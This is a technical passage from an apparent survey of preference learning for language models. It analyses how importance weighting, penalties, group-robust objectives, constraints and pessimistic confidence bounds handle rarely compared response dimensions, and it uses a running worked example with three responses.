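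Reweighting only makes the dataset look balanced. The weighted information matrix is diag(990, 990), so the smallest eigenvalue rises from 10 to 990. Software that treats the weights as counts will report a standard error of 0.064 for B instead of the true 0.63. Anyone who checks coverage after weighting should therefore use the unweighted matrix, or they will wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

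Oversampling gives the same result, since 99 copies of a record are equivalent to a weight of 99. Undersampling is worse. Keeping only ten of A's comparisons balances the matrix at diag(10, 10) but raises A's standard error to 0.64. If the learner breaks ties at random, it then picks B or the baseline O instead of A about 47% of the time.

### What weights cost in precision

The A/B/O dataset is actually a lucky case, because there the weights do no harm. In general they make the estimate noisier. Take a single feature and write $s_i$ for the slope of the logistic function at comparison $i$, which is also the variance of that choice. In large samples, the variance of the weighted estimate is approximately the left side of

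$$\frac{\sum_i \omega_i^2 s_i x_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \omega_i s_i x_i^2\right)^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i x_i^2}.$$

The right side is the variance without weights, and the inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal only if every comparison that informs the estimate has the same weight. This holds for B's weight in the example because all ten relevant comparisons have a weight of 99, which cancels.

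Now suppose that all 1,000 comparisons test the same feature, such as whether a response includes a worked example. In 990 of them the prompt is an everyday question, and in 10 it is a legal one. People value worked examples equally in both. A developer who worries about the legal questions gives those ten comparisons a weight of 99. A standard way to measure the cost is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision:

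$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2} = \frac{1980^2}{99{,}000} \approx 40.$$

Reweighting gives ten noisy choices as much influence as the other 990 together, which raises the standard error from about 0.063 to 0.32. The 1,000 comparisons the developer paid for now give only the precision of 40.

Weights based on whole responses can be far more extreme. In large samples, the effective sample size is $n$ divided by the average weight over the target distribution. Ye and colleagues cited a density ratio of 72 billion. If the average weight were that large, the formula would give an effective sample size far below one for a dataset of a million comparisons, so in practice a few records would determine the fit. Capping the weights limits this, but then the weighted data no longer match the target distribution.

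### Why the unweighted fit is hard to beat

Statisticians call the underlying problem *covariate shift*. The questions asked in training differ from those that matter later, but the way people answer any given question stays the same. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) is the classic treatment of the weighted estimate above.

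If the model is correct, the average loss on the training data and the average loss on the target are minimized by the same parameters, even though the two averages differ. This difference alone therefore does not make weighting necessary. Tian (2024) derives this result in *Lecture 3*. The true parameters give the lowest expected loss on each question because they predict the correct probabilities, so they also give the lowest average over any mix of questions. Changing the mix does change how sharply the average loss rises around the true parameters.

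Shimodaira showed that, in large samples, the unweighted maximum likelihood estimate is the most precise of all the weighted ones when the model is correct. This left open whether a cleverer method could do better. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answer that none can, up to a constant factor. Write $I_S$ for the average information per comparison in the data and $I_T$ for the same quantity in the target distribution. They show that the extra prediction loss of the unweighted fit on the target is, up to constants and logarithms,

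$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\left(I_T\, I_S^{-1}\right)}{n},$$

and that every other algorithm has a worst-case loss of the same order. Unlike the guarantee for the weighted estimate, this one needs no cap on the density ratio.

For the A/B/O dataset and an evenly split target, the trace is 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01, or 50.5, compared with 2 for a balanced dataset. The 1,000 comparisons therefore predict choices on the balanced target about as precisely as 40 balanced comparisons would. This figure matches the effective sample size above, but the cause is different. In the worked example, the developer lost precision by adding weights and could recover it by removing them. Here the imbalance itself causes the loss, and no later change to the records can undo it.

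The theorem has three limits that matter for preference learning. It covers only prediction loss, so a learner might still choose better responses with an equally poor estimate. It assumes that the data identify every direction. It also holds only above a threshold number of comparisons, which in Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example grows with at least the fourth power of the number of features. They acknowledge that this threshold may be too high, but ten comparisons of B would probably fall below a lower one too.

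### When the model is wrong

The argument depends on the model being correct. Ge and colleagues consider this increasingly realistic, because large models can represent almost any pattern. However, they also assume that the loss has a unique minimum, and it usually has many when the model has more parameters than there are comparisons. They list this case as future work.

For a simple linear reward, the model is often clearly wrong. Take the sustainability theme that raters in Community Alignment disliked where it was irrelevant. Suppose that 990 comparisons come from prompts unrelated to the environment, and people choose the response with the theme in 396 of them, or 40%. Another ten come from prompts about the environment, and there people choose it eight times. A model with a single weight for sustainability has to compromise:

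- Without importance weights, the theme wins 404 of 1,000 comparisons, and the estimate is log(404/596), or −0.39.
- With a weight of 99 on the ten environmental comparisons, it wins 1,188 out of a weighted total of 1,980, which is 60%. The estimate is log(1188/792), or 0.41.

Weights can therefore change the sign of an estimate when one parameter has to describe two different preferences. The first model wrongly leaves sustainability out of answers about the environment, and the second puts it into answers where most people don't want it. The weights determine which mistake the learner makes, and someone has to make that choice on grounds other than statistics. The second estimate also has a standard error of about 0.27, because ten comparisons supply half of its evidence.

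Ge and colleagues prove that in some cases where the model is wrong, the unweighted fit converges to the wrong answer for the target while the weighted fit converges to the best available one. Their result that the weighted fit is optimal covers only specially constructed cases, so it is much weaker than the result for correct models. They also report that the answer changes for kernel regression, which can fit almost any smooth function. Ma and colleagues (2023) showed that unweighted kernel regression can be worse than necessary, and that weighting it with capped ratios is optimal under fairly broad conditions.

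In the sustainability example, a better fix is to add a second parameter, so that the model can value sustainability differently in questions about the environment. This removes the compromise, but it also removes the effect of the weights, because the new parameter depends only on the ten environmental comparisons. Its standard error is about 0.8. A richer model fixes the misspecification but leaves the problem of missing data, which weights can't solve.

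### Weights against a penalty

The weights also matter if the learner penalizes large parameters, as most do. Suppose the A/B/O learner adds $5\,\|w\|^2$ to its loss. The penalty lowers A's estimate, which is based on 990 comparisons, only from 0.30 to 0.29, but it shrinks B's estimate, which is based on ten, by roughly 80%. A weight of 99 makes B's ten comparisons count as much as A's 990, so the penalty then has little effect on B's estimate.

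| B's wins out of 10 | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty and a weight of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 0.24 | 1.31 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 0.32 | 1.99 |
| 10 | infinite | 0.40 | 3.35 |

With the penalty alone, B has to win at least nine comparisons to overtake A. This happens in 11 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, so the error rate drops from 38% to 1%. Adding the weights raises the error rate back to 38%. A developer who saw that the penalty suppresses the rare dimension and added weights to correct for this would make the learner much worse.

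That comparison favors the penalty, though, because the penalty pulls B's estimate towards zero, which happens to be the true value. If people's true weight on B were 1, B would be the best response, and the penalized learner would pick it only about 20% of the time, while the learner with both the penalty and the weights would pick it about 90% of the time. The weights remove a bias but bring back the variance that the bias was suppressing. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much people care about the rare dimension, which the data don't show. If the developer has a reason to expect that people care about it, weakening the penalty in that direction has the same effect and makes that assumption more explicit.

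### Models that can fit every label

Reweighting may also have little effect on large neural networks. They can often fit every training label, and then there may be no trade-off between fitting common comparisons and fitting rare ones for the reweighting to change.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a result of this kind in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the unweighted average loss. Their result covers fixed importance weights and methods that change the weights during training, such as raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

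The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds a multiple of each example's feature vector to the parameters. Reweighting changes the multiples but not the vectors, so the parameters can only move within the space that the vectors span. If the vectors are linearly independent, exactly one point in this space fits all the labels, so every weighting scheme that fits the data perfectly ends there. With logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but for any fixed positive weights their direction converges to the one that separates the examples by the widest margin.

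Zhai and colleagues demonstrate the squared-loss result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a linear model of 784 parameters. Ordinary training, importance weighting and a method that targets the worst group all produced the same parameters. Adding a penalty with a strength of 0.1 did not change this. With a penalty of 10, the three methods gave different results, but none of them fitted the training data fully. Their theory for very wide neural networks likewise shows that a penalty must noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before reweighting can matter.

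How far this applies to preference data depends on the dataset. If several people judge the same pair and disagree, as happens for both pairs in the A/B/O dataset, no reward model can fit all the labels, so the trained model is still a compromise between them. If each pair has only one judgment, a large model may be able to memorize them all. The theorems also assume a linear model or an extremely wide network, trained until the loss stops falling. A developer who makes only one or two passes over the data stops well before then, so the weights can still influence the result. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they cite two large comparisons in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training in real applications, even with early stopping.

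They also list ways around their result, such as getting more data, starting from a better pretrained model, or changing the loss. Some losses require a larger margin on examples from small groups. Others fall off more slowly than the logistic loss, so the weights still affect the final direction. These losses come from classification, where each example has a correct label, and they fit preference data less well. The logistic loss in the Bradley–Terry model reflects an assumption about how often people choose the worse response. A loss that requires a wide margin for the rare comparisons would treat ten noisy choices as if they were reliable, and push B's estimate further in whatever direction the noise had already moved it.

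### Offline reinforcement learning has a different imbalance

Reweighting has a better record in offline reinforcement learning. The reason is that the word "imbalanced" means something else there.

An offline reinforcement learner trains on recorded *trajectories*, which are sequences of situations, actions and rewards. It usually stays close to the recorded behavior to avoid overrating actions that aren't in the data. If most of that behavior was bad, the learner ends up copying it. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) call a dataset imbalanced if a few of its trajectories have high returns (total rewards) and many have low ones. Their example is driving data, which come mostly from average drivers.

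Their method, density-ratio weighting, trains a neural network to assign a weight to each recorded situation and action. Training maximizes the average weighted reward, subject to two penalties. The first keeps the weighted data close to what a single policy could produce, since a policy can take an action only in situations it reaches. The second stops the weights from concentrating on a few records. The learner then stays close to the weighted data instead of the original data.

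Hong and colleagues tested this on 72 datasets of simulated walking robots. The datasets mixed trajectories from a random policy with a 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% share from a much better one. Thirty-two datasets had trajectories with similar starting points, eight were versions of these cut to 50,000 recorded actions, and 32 had varied starting points and lengths. They combined their weights with three standard offline algorithms and ran each with three random seeds.

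Density-ratio weighting beat uniform sampling in all three groups, but it less consistently beat a simpler method that samples more from trajectories with high returns. On the 32 datasets with similar starting points, it did not beat the simpler method unless it built on that method's sampling. When starting points varied, it did clearly better. A poor policy can get a high return if it happens to start near the goal, and a method based only on returns will copy it. Hong and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee for their method.

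An earlier paper, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021), is closer to the idea of rare dimensions because its weights depend on rarity rather than reward. It groups records with similar situations, actions and rewards into clusters, then samples more often from small clusters and gives their records a higher weight in the loss. In a test with 900,000 records from a random policy and 100,000 from an expert, two clusters separated the sources well, with about 4–5% of the expert records in the wrong cluster.

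They built this on conservative Q-learning (CQL), an algorithm designed to underestimate the value of actions that don't appear in the data. The table shows their largest score changes on a standard benchmark, where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Task and source of the data | CQL | With clustering and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 58.0 | 96.8 |
| Walker2d, training history of a mediocre policy | 26.7 | 46.2 |
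| Hopper, training history of a mediocre policy | 48.6 | 65.2 |
| Walker2d, expert policy | 153.9 | 108.3 |

Across all 15 tasks, scores rose on eight and fell on seven, and the average rose from 66.5 to 69.5. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the weights, because the method also makes CQL less pessimistic through a separate change to its value estimates, and the paper never tests the two changes separately. The biggest gain was on Hopper data generated by a single mediocre policy, where one would expect clusters of good and bad behavior to matter less. On datasets that mixed random and expert records in known proportions, the method clearly beat CQL for two of the three robots and about matched it for the third.

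In these experiments, the dataset already contains the evidence the learner needs. It records the reward each trajectory earned, and even 1% of a million records is 10,000 actions by a competent policy. The learner fails because it also copies the other 99%, and weights fix this by changing which actions it copies. Reweighting can't do the same for B, because its ten comparisons contain too little evidence.

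Zhang, Shao and colleagues warn that extra weight on rare records can inflate the estimated value of similar actions that nobody tried, so they also apply a stricter penalty around those records. Other methods instead give uncertain actions less weight, as the discussion of training the policy directly on comparisons explains below.

### Training for the worst-off group

Reweighting is sometimes used to make a model fairer to different groups of people rather than to improve the estimate. If 95% of raters come from one group and 5% from another, a single model fitted to everyone will mostly reflect the larger group. This is the same misspecification problem as before, but across groups of people instead of prompts.

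Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average DPO loss with the loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{g} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g),$$

where $D_g$ holds the comparisons of group $g$. This is equivalent to a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses weights on the groups, trying to make the weighted loss as large as possible. The training algorithm alternates between the two:

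1. Draw a random comparison from the whole dataset and note which group it came from.
2. Increase that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss on this comparison, then rescale all the group weights so that they add up to one.
3. Update the policy on the comparison, multiplied by the group's weight.

Steps 2 and 3 also multiply the loss by $N/N_g$, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the group. A group with 10 of 1,000 comparisons comes up in only 1% of draws, and multiplying its loss by 100 makes up for this. Small groups therefore count as much as large ones even before the algorithm starts to favor groups with high losses. However, this also means that a few comparisons can change the policy a lot.

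Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on survey data about opinions in different countries. They report significantly better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller differences in loss between groups than with non-robust methods. They also warn that focusing on the worst group can be overly conservative and lower average performance, and describe a compromise between worst-group and average performance. They prove that the algorithm converges for certain losses, but the proof concerns solving the game on the available data and does not show how well the policy serves a group with few comparisons.

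The method adds the group's identity to the prompt, so the policy can respond differently to different groups. If the policy had entirely separate parameters for each group, it could minimize each group's loss independently, and the group weights would again have no effect. The weights matter to the extent that groups share parameters, as they do in a language model.

A high loss also doesn't reliably show which group lacks data. The A/B/O dataset can be split into two groups, the comparisons of A and the comparisons of B. People choose A over O about 57% of the time, so even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.682 on A's comparisons. If B wins six of its ten comparisons by chance, the fitted model's average loss on them is 0.673. With seven wins it is 0.611, and with more wins it is lower still. So whenever the learner wrongly picks B, B's comparisons have the lower loss, and the algorithm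 would shift weight towards A. A small group can have a low training loss because the model has fitted its noise. Measuring loss on held-out comparisons would avoid this, but a group of ten is too small to set any aside.

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), the broader family to which this method belongs, does not need named groups. It trains against the worst distribution within some distance of the data. Zhai and colleagues note that when the data stand in for the true distribution, every distribution DRO covers is a reweighting of the existing examples. DRO can therefore protect against a change in the mix of comparisons, but if no pair in the dataset differs in some respect, even the worst case contains no such pair.

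### Guaranteeing a minimum instead

One can also protect a group without touching the data. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, have the learner maximize the reward of a target population on the condition that a protected group's average reward stays above a chosen minimum. Both populations judge the same pairs of responses. The learner fits a separate reward for each, $\hat r_1$ for the target population and $\hat r_2$ for the protected group, by ordinary maximum likelihood. It then uses a policy of the form

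$$\pi(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_1(x,a) + \mu\, \hat r_2(x,a)}{\eta}\right),$$

where $x$ is now the prompt, $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\eta$ sets how closely the policy stays to it. The multiplier $\mu$ starts at zero and rises until the protected group's estimated reward reaches the minimum. It works like a weight on the group, but it enters after the estimation. How much the group should matter and how well the learner knows its preferences thus remain separate questions, whereas weights on the data mix them together.

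The constraint applies to an estimated reward, so the true reward can still fall below the minimum. Latham and Moharrami bound the shortfall by the estimation error for the protected group, plus a term that vanishes as the algorithm runs longer. Their simplest bound on that error, like the earlier ones, gets looser as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks. A conservative version of the algorithm raises the minimum by the size of the possible error, which gives a firmer guarantee. If no policy's estimated reward meets the raised minimum, the algorithm stops and reports this.

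With the A/B/O data, the algorithm would usually have to stop. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and set the unspecified constant in the error bound to 1. At 95% confidence, the bound for the reward of B is about 7.4, even though two rewards in that range can differ by at most 2. Even with the bound cut to 2, the conservative version could certify only a minimum below −1, which every policy meets anyway. Splitting the same 1,000 comparisons evenly would lower the bound to about 1.05, which is still wide but would allow the algorithm to certify a minimum above −1.

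The minimum itself is also hard to define. Comparisons only reveal differences in reward, so a minimum of 0.5 has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point. Latham and Moharrami suggest requiring a certain improvement over the reference policy instead, which avoids this problem but is a different guarantee. In either form, the minimum applies to the average over prompts, so the policy may still serve the group badly on some of them.

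Latham and Moharrami's experiment does not yet show that the method protects anyone. It uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 74,000 training comparisons with separate labels for which response is safer and which is more helpful. The two "populations" are therefore two criteria, with safety as the objective and helpfulness as the constraint. The policy only chooses between the two responses in each pair, and they set the minimum helpfulness at 70% of the way from the reference policy's score to the highest attainable. On the 7,000 test comparisons, the policy met this minimum, scoring −0.629 against a required −0.647. However, the scores come from the same fitted rewards that the policy was optimizing, and, as they point out, such scores do not measure people's true welfare.

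## Can a learner do well by distrusting its uncertain estimates?

Reweighting adds no information about B. But a learner that accounts for uncertainty in its estimates can avoid being misled when B wins often by chance. Pessimism ranks policies by a lower confidence bound, so an option with a modest estimate from 990 comparisons can rank above one with a higher estimate from ten.

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a new policy can reach situations that the data barely cover, and the learner may greatly overestimate how well it will do there. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) made the rule for updating value estimates more conservative. In certain settings, its algorithm finds approximately the best policy within the situations and actions that the data explored. Lower confidence bounds became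 common in theoretical work from 2021 onwards, according to *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025). In 2023, Zhu and colleagues applied them to comparisons.

### Scoring each policy by its worst case

Their algorithm, pessimistic maximum likelihood, has four steps:

1. Fit the weights $\hat w$ by maximum likelihood.
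2. Build a confidence set of all weight vectors within a distance $f$ of $\hat w$, measured in the data's norm. The error bound from the first section supplies $f$, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$.
3. Score each policy by the lowest value it would have under any weights in the set.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

A trusting learner, by contrast, fits the weights and then chooses the policy with the highest estimated value.

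Step 3 has a closed form. Write $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the average features of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives, and $v$ for a reference vector. The score is

$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)\cdot \hat w \;-\; f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|_2.$$

The first term is the ordinary estimate. The second is a penalty equal to $f$ times the coverage factor from the first section. In the A/B/O example, with O's features as the reference vector and $\lambda = 0$, B's penalty is about ten times A's.

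The guarantee includes a reference vector $v$ because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In Zhu and colleagues' example from the first section, the two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). If $v$ is zero, the coverage factor of (1, 1) grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks, and the guarantee becomes useless. If $v$ is (1, 0), the factor is at most 1.

To see why the worst-case score helps, let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, $\hat\pi$ the chosen one, and $J$ the true value measured relative to $v$. The loss splits into three parts:

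$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The second part is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The third is not positive either if the confidence set contains the true weights, because a policy's worst case can't exceed its true value. Only the first part remains, which is the amount by which the learner underrates the best policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

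$$\text{suboptimality} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\;\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)\big\|_2.$$

The bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy, $\pi^*$, but not on how well they cover other policies. This is the single-policy coverage condition. The same argument works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

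### Where trust fails and caution succeeds

The four-response problem from the first section shows the difference. Of its $n$ comparisons, only one tests a feature that people dislike. The best response has only the well-tested feature, so its coverage factor stays close to 1 as $n$ grows. The responses with the disliked feature have factors of about $\sqrt n$. Since $f$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the best response's penalty shrinks toward zero, while the penalty on responses with the disliked feature stays roughly constant. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic learner's loss is at most $C\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

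The trusting learner's expected loss, by contrast, stays above 0.1 at every sample size. The proof assumes more than 500 comparisons, but the result also holds for smaller datasets. The learner almost always loses at least 1 when the single test misleads it, so its expected loss is at least about 0.26.

No learner can improve on the pessimistic rate in general. Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which the best policy's coverage factor is at most $\Lambda$. For $\Lambda$ of at least 2, more than six features and enough comparisons, they construct problems in which every learner's worst-case loss is at least a constant times

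$$\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}.$$

The construction is essentially the A/B/O example repeated across many prompts. For each prompt, most comparisons test one response against a baseline, and a few test another response against the same baseline. The rarely tested response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the other, and a learner can't tell which from the data, so any learner must guess wrong on a fair share of the prompts. The upper bound scales with $\Lambda$, $d$ and $n$ in the same way as the lower bound, so pessimism is optimal up to constants for this class of problems.

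### What caution costs

The A/B/O example shows what the learner gives up. Suppose it knows that A's weight is 0.3 and computes an exact confidence interval for B's weight from B's ten comparisons. It picks B only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.3. The table shows how often the learner picks B if people don't care about B's feature (weight 0), so A is best, and if they care about it a lot (weight 1), so B is best.

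| Confidence interval | Wins B needs out of 10 | Picks B if its weight is 0 | Picks B if its weight is 1 | Expected loss if weight is 0 | Expected loss if weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trusting) | 6 | 38% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 8 | 5% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 9 | 1% | 20% | 0.003 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 10 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.0003 | 0.67 |

With a 95% interval, the learner almost never picks a worthless B, but it misses a valuable B 96% of the time. If B could only be worthless or valuable in these two ways, the 95% interval would do better than trusting the estimate only when the chance that people care about B is below about 16%.

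Caution limits the harm from a rarely compared dimension but gives the learner no new information about it, so B's estimate stays as uncertain as before. This uncertainty can persist even after a developer deploys the cautious policy and collects comparisons of its responses, because those comparisons will hardly ever include B.

The case for caution gets stronger as the number of thin dimensions grows. Suppose that, besides A, there are 20 worthless responses, each compared with O ten times. The chance that at least one of them wins six or more comparisons is over 99.9%, so the trusting learner almost always makes a mistake. The learner with 95% intervals makes one about 2% of the time. A language model can vary its responses in many more than 20 ways, and training a policy to maximize the estimated reward will tend to push it toward whichever variations the learner has overrated.

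The choice of reference vector can affect which option a cautious learner picks, though it never affects a trusting learner's pick. The reference itself has no penalty, so with O as the reference, the cautious learner needs evidence before it moves away from O. With B as the reference, it picks A only if B's weight is clearly below 0.3, which at 95% confidence requires B to win at most two of its ten comparisons. If B's weight is 0, the learner then picks B about 95% of the time, far more often than if it had trusted its estimates. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here is O because it appears in every comparison.

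The theory doesn't determine how wide the confidence set should be in practice. If the unknown constant $C$ and the caps $L$ and $B$ are all 1 and the confidence level is 95%, the penalty is about 0.68 for A, 6.7 for B and zero for O. A's estimate of 0.3 is smaller than its penalty, so the learner would answer with O every time and lose 0.3. It would need about 5,000 comparisons in the same proportions to pick A, even though 1,000 already make it clear that people prefer A to O. A developer who wants a useful learner will therefore have to choose a smaller $f$ than the theorem requires and give up the formal guarantee.

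### Optimal for which problems?

The lower bound shows that pessimism is optimal only for problems where the data cover the best policy well. In the A/B/O example, if $\Lambda$ is below 10, that class contains no problem in which B is the best response, so the optimality result excludes the cases where the cautious learner fails.

If B's weight could be anything, however, trusting the estimates is better in this example by the plain worst-case standard. The trusting learner's expected loss is highest, at about 0.13, when people slightly dislike B's feature (a weight near −0.2). For the learner that uses a 95% interval, the highest expected loss is about 1.24, when B's weight is about 2.2 and the learner still picks A 65% of the time.

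Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that no algorithm learning from a fixed dataset can do nearly as well as possible on every individual problem. Theorists commonly use this standard for algorithms that collect their own data. The example here shows why it fails for fixed datasets. A learner that always picks A is perfect when B is worthless, and one that always picks B is perfect when B is valuable. Ten comparisons are too few for any learner to match both.

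Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a *weighted* worst case, which accounts for how hard it is to predict the value of the best option, and show that this criterion can justify pessimism. If B is worthless, the best option is A, whose value can be estimated accurately from the data, so a loss should count heavily against the learner. If B is valuable, the data provide little information about the value of the best option, so it is more reasonable to count a loss less heavily. This standard is sensible when the data were collected by people who chose good responses. It is less convincing when a dimension is rare only because language models seldom produce it, since its rarity is then little evidence of how much people would value it.

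### Trusting the estimate but staying close to a reference

Developers often limit overestimates in another way, by penalizing the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where a larger $\eta$ keeps the policy closer. The best policy for this objective gives response $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\eta}$.

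Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that a learner with this objective can use its estimated reward directly, with no confidence set. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response between $e^{-1/\eta}$ and $e^{1/\eta}$ times the probability that the reference policy gives it. If the data cover the reference policy, they therefore cover every candidate to some extent. For a loss of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

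$$n \;\ge\; \frac{6}{\eta}\; e^{2/\eta+1}\; C_0\; \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

comparisons, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. $C_0$ measures coverage of the reference policy, as the largest density ratio between pairs of its responses and the pairs in the data. Halving the loss takes only twice as many comparisons, whereas it takes four times as many when the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The learner also avoids the optimization over confidence sets, which is often expensive.

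Despite this result, the thin dimension can still do harm when $\eta$ is small. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and O with the same frequencies as in the A/B/O dataset: 49.5%, 0.5% and 50%. B has won seven of its ten comparisons, so its estimated weight is 0.85. With $\eta = 1$, the learned policy gives B only 1% of the time, so the overestimate does almost no damage. With $\eta = 0.1$, it gives B 70% of the time. The factor $e^{2/\eta+1}$ reflects this sensitivity, rising from about 20 when $\eta$ is 1 to about 1.3 billion when $\eta$ is 0.1.

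Training runs may well be closer to the second case. In one experiment described below, a language model trained with a KL penalty ended up at a KL divergence of 9.2 from its reference policy. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the divergence can't exceed $1/\eta$, so a divergence of 9.2 would require $\eta$ to be at most about 0.11. The factor is then at least 270 million. The number of comparisons actually needed may be much smaller, but the theorem's guarantee is of little use at that distance.

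Wu and colleagues also measure success differently, by comparing the learned policy with the best policy for the *penalized* objective. Suppose people's weight on B is 1, so always answering with B would be best for them. With $\eta = 1$, the best penalized policy still gives B only 1.2% of the time. A learner that matches this policy has no loss by this measure, yet it gives B almost as rarely as the pessimistic learner does. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) likewise distinguishes between making a good decision and recovering the whole penalized policy, and finds different rates for the two.

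The experiments also don't settle whether trusting the estimates is enough when the dataset is fixed, because Wu and colleagues mainly simulated learners that keep collecting comparisons. In these simulations, with six possible responses and $\eta = 1$, the learner that trusted its estimates did about as well as learners that deliberately favored uncertain responses, though its total loss was slightly higher.

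### What pessimism adds to a KL penalty

The exponential factor comes from relying on the KL penalty alone. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a learner that uses both a KL penalty and a confidence penalty. This learner observes rewards directly instead of comparisons. It subtracts an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ from each response's average reward, where $N$ now counts how often the response appears in the data. It then applies the usual formula for the penalized policy to these lowered rewards.

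The guarantee for this learner depends on $C^*$, the largest density ratio between the best penalized policy and the reference policy, which also generated the data. $C^*$ can be as large as $e^{1/\eta}$ but is often much smaller. In the A/B/O example with $\eta = 0.1$ and a worthless B, the best penalized policy gives A 95% of the time, so $C^*$ is about 1.9, while $e^{1/\eta}$ is about 22,000. The pessimistic learner's guarantee requires the data to cover only the best penalized policy, while the trusting learner's bound depends on the candidate policy that the data cover worst.

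Ji and colleagues also show that the fast rate holds only when the KL penalty is strong enough for the amount of data. With a weaker penalty, the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ again. They prove lower bounds that match both rates up to logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm could improve little on these rates for problems of this kind.

Zhao and colleagues had already shown that, under a KL penalty, single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for the fast rate, and they extend their analysis to comparisons. If the penalty is instead an *f*-divergence with a strongly convex $f$ (unlike the KL divergence's), a learner can achieve the fast rate without pessimism or any coverage condition.

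This sounds like a solution to the problem of thin dimensions, but the A/B/O example suggests otherwise. Take a penalty of $\eta/2$ times the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1, which meets Zhao and colleagues' condition. The density ratio then grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. After seven wins out of ten, and with $\eta = 0.1$, the policy gives B 3.7% of the time instead of 70%. However, the policy cannot give B much more often than this even if people value it highly. The guarantee needs no coverage because the penalty itself rules out policies that rely heavily on rare responses. (The same value of $\eta$ doesn't mean the same strictness for the two penalties, so only the direction of the difference is informative.)

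### Pessimistic neural reward models

Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network, because the confidence set no longer has a simple form. They list several heuristic substitutes, such as conservative Q-learning, the algorithm from the previous section that by design underestimates untested actions. They also argue that the KL penalty used to train InstructGPT is a form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

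The KL penalty is a crude form of it, though, because it discourages a harmless rewording of A as well as a move to B. A feature-based penalty would discourage only the move to B, if the features express what people care about.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model instead, so that the policy can maximize the reward without a KL penalty. They call the method PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. It starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

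1. For a batch of prompts, sample several responses from a base model and keep the one with the highest current reward. This is called rejection sampling or best-of-*n* sampling.
2. Compare the average reward of these chosen responses with the average reward of a reference policy's responses.
3. Adjust the reward model to shrink this gap while still predicting the recorded choices well.

Formally, the method looks for the reward $r$ that minimizes

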